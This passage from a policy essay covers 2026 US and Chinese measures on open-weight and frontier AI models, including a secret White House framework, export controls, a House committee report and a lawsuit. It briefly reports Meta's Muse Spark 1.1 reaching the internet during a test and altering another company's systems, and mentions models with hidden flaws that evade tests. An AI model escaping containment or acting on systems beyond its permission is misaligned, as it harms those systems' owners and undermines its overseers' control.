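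On August 4, officials described the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with Nvidia staff also present. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but didn't clearly define either. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said they were considering whether to include open models later.

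The White House kept the document secret. Companies could read it at the meeting but not photograph it, so they had to rely partly on memory. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the document included no process for telling the public about real incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach.

People with opposite views disliked the result. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned of something similar in June. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most companies join, and that developers can't easily prepare for a secret test.

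Others thought the framework covered too little. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so the exemption mostly helps Chinese companies. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer replied that a voluntary program was never the right tool for Kimi K3.

Hoefer is right about Chinese developers, but that doesn't explain why American open models are exempt. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, used Meta as the example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August definition, publishing them would take the model out of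 the program, even though Meta could no longer correct it after release as it could a closed model.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban but thinks the government should ban particular models that fail a safety review. He argues that such a ban could be enforced because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, and American law can reach both. This would make a dangerous model much harder for casual users to find, as bans have done with other illegal material, but it would do less against a determined group. LLaMA spread from a message board in 2023, and anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost, which isn't true of the guns that MacCarthy uses as a comparison. He accepts that offshore computers are a serious gap and wants an agreement with China to close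 it.

### Export controls and disclosure

Export controls work best when someone can still cut off access. After the June 12 order, Anthropic could disable its two restricted models worldwide because it ran them on computers it controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can't recall published weights but can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest example is chips, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. Chip controls may delay the next Kimi model, but they can't affect Kimi weights that people already have.

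The Entity List is a weaker tool against open models. Z.ai, which the House committees call by its older name, Zhipu, was on the list and still published GLM-5.3. Listing can make it harder for a company to buy American technology, but people can download the company's weights without its help. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation.

The Treasury and the White House science office also considered a gentler measure, making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November 18. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The measure would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it uses only a few Chinese models, all through American providers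 that keep its data separate.

Disclosure would do nothing about catastrophic misuse. Amodei's objection to a ban applies here too, since a terrorist is unlikely to be running a legitimate American business and even less likely to make the disclosure. Disclosure might still embarrass some companies into changing suppliers, and customers might reasonably want the information.

### The House committees' report

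On November 20 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace that equipment.

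The comparison works better for economics than for security. Network equipment usually depends on its maker for parts and updates, whereas a company can run downloaded weights on its own computers with no connection to China. But the committees also worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A model with a hidden flaw could write insecure code for a bank. Restricting the model's use would help in that case, because the harm would fall on those who chose to use it. This problem differs from that of a terrorist using a model that works as expected.

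The committees offer some evidence of misuse. Over several days in late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence than the August attack on Taiwan, where it was unclear whether the attackers had used an open model. Even so, the attacker might have used the DeepSeek model through an online service rather than a private copy, and the breaches were far from catastrophic. A rule against American companies using DeepSeek would not have prevented them.

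The 12 recommendations mostly concern dependence on China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American open-weight program, a record of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. That could help against misuse, because officials would learn earlier what attackers can download.

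A strong American open model would reduce dependence on China but would not reduce misuse unless it were safer than its Chinese rivals and attackers had no access to those rivals. In September Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative from Virginia, wanted to amend another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to address containing models during testing. Containment would help prevent accidents like OpenAI's, but it has little bearing on how people use a published model.

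### China's draft controls

On October 16, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Chinese controls could invalidate a common argument by American opponents of restriction, that Chinese companies will publish equivalent models whatever Washington does.

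The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The American order of June 12, by contrast, treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available.

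Even a simplified license could let officials delay or refuse the first release of a future model, depending on how they apply the rules. ChinaTalk reported that until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance. The House committees noted reports that Beijing had considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If China held back its strongest models, an American decision to withhold weights would achieve more than it does now. American companies would also have a better chance of supplying the open models the rest of the world builds on, which would strengthen the commercial case for publishing.

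### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and uses company leaders' warnings about the threat to humanity as evidence.

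This goes much further than any federal measure, and further than Amodei, who rejects a pause. It would apply to both open and closed models, because it restricts building models rather than releasing them. But a California court can't order Moonshot or Z.ai to stop in the same way. If the plaintiffs won, the five companies' existing models would remain in use, and Chinese developers could eventually take the lead, though they would have no newer models from those companies to distill.

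The suit could also reduce what the public learns about dangerous abilities. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from developers' own tests and warnings. If courts treat these disclosures as evidence against the companies that make them, executives and their lawyers will have a reason to say less.
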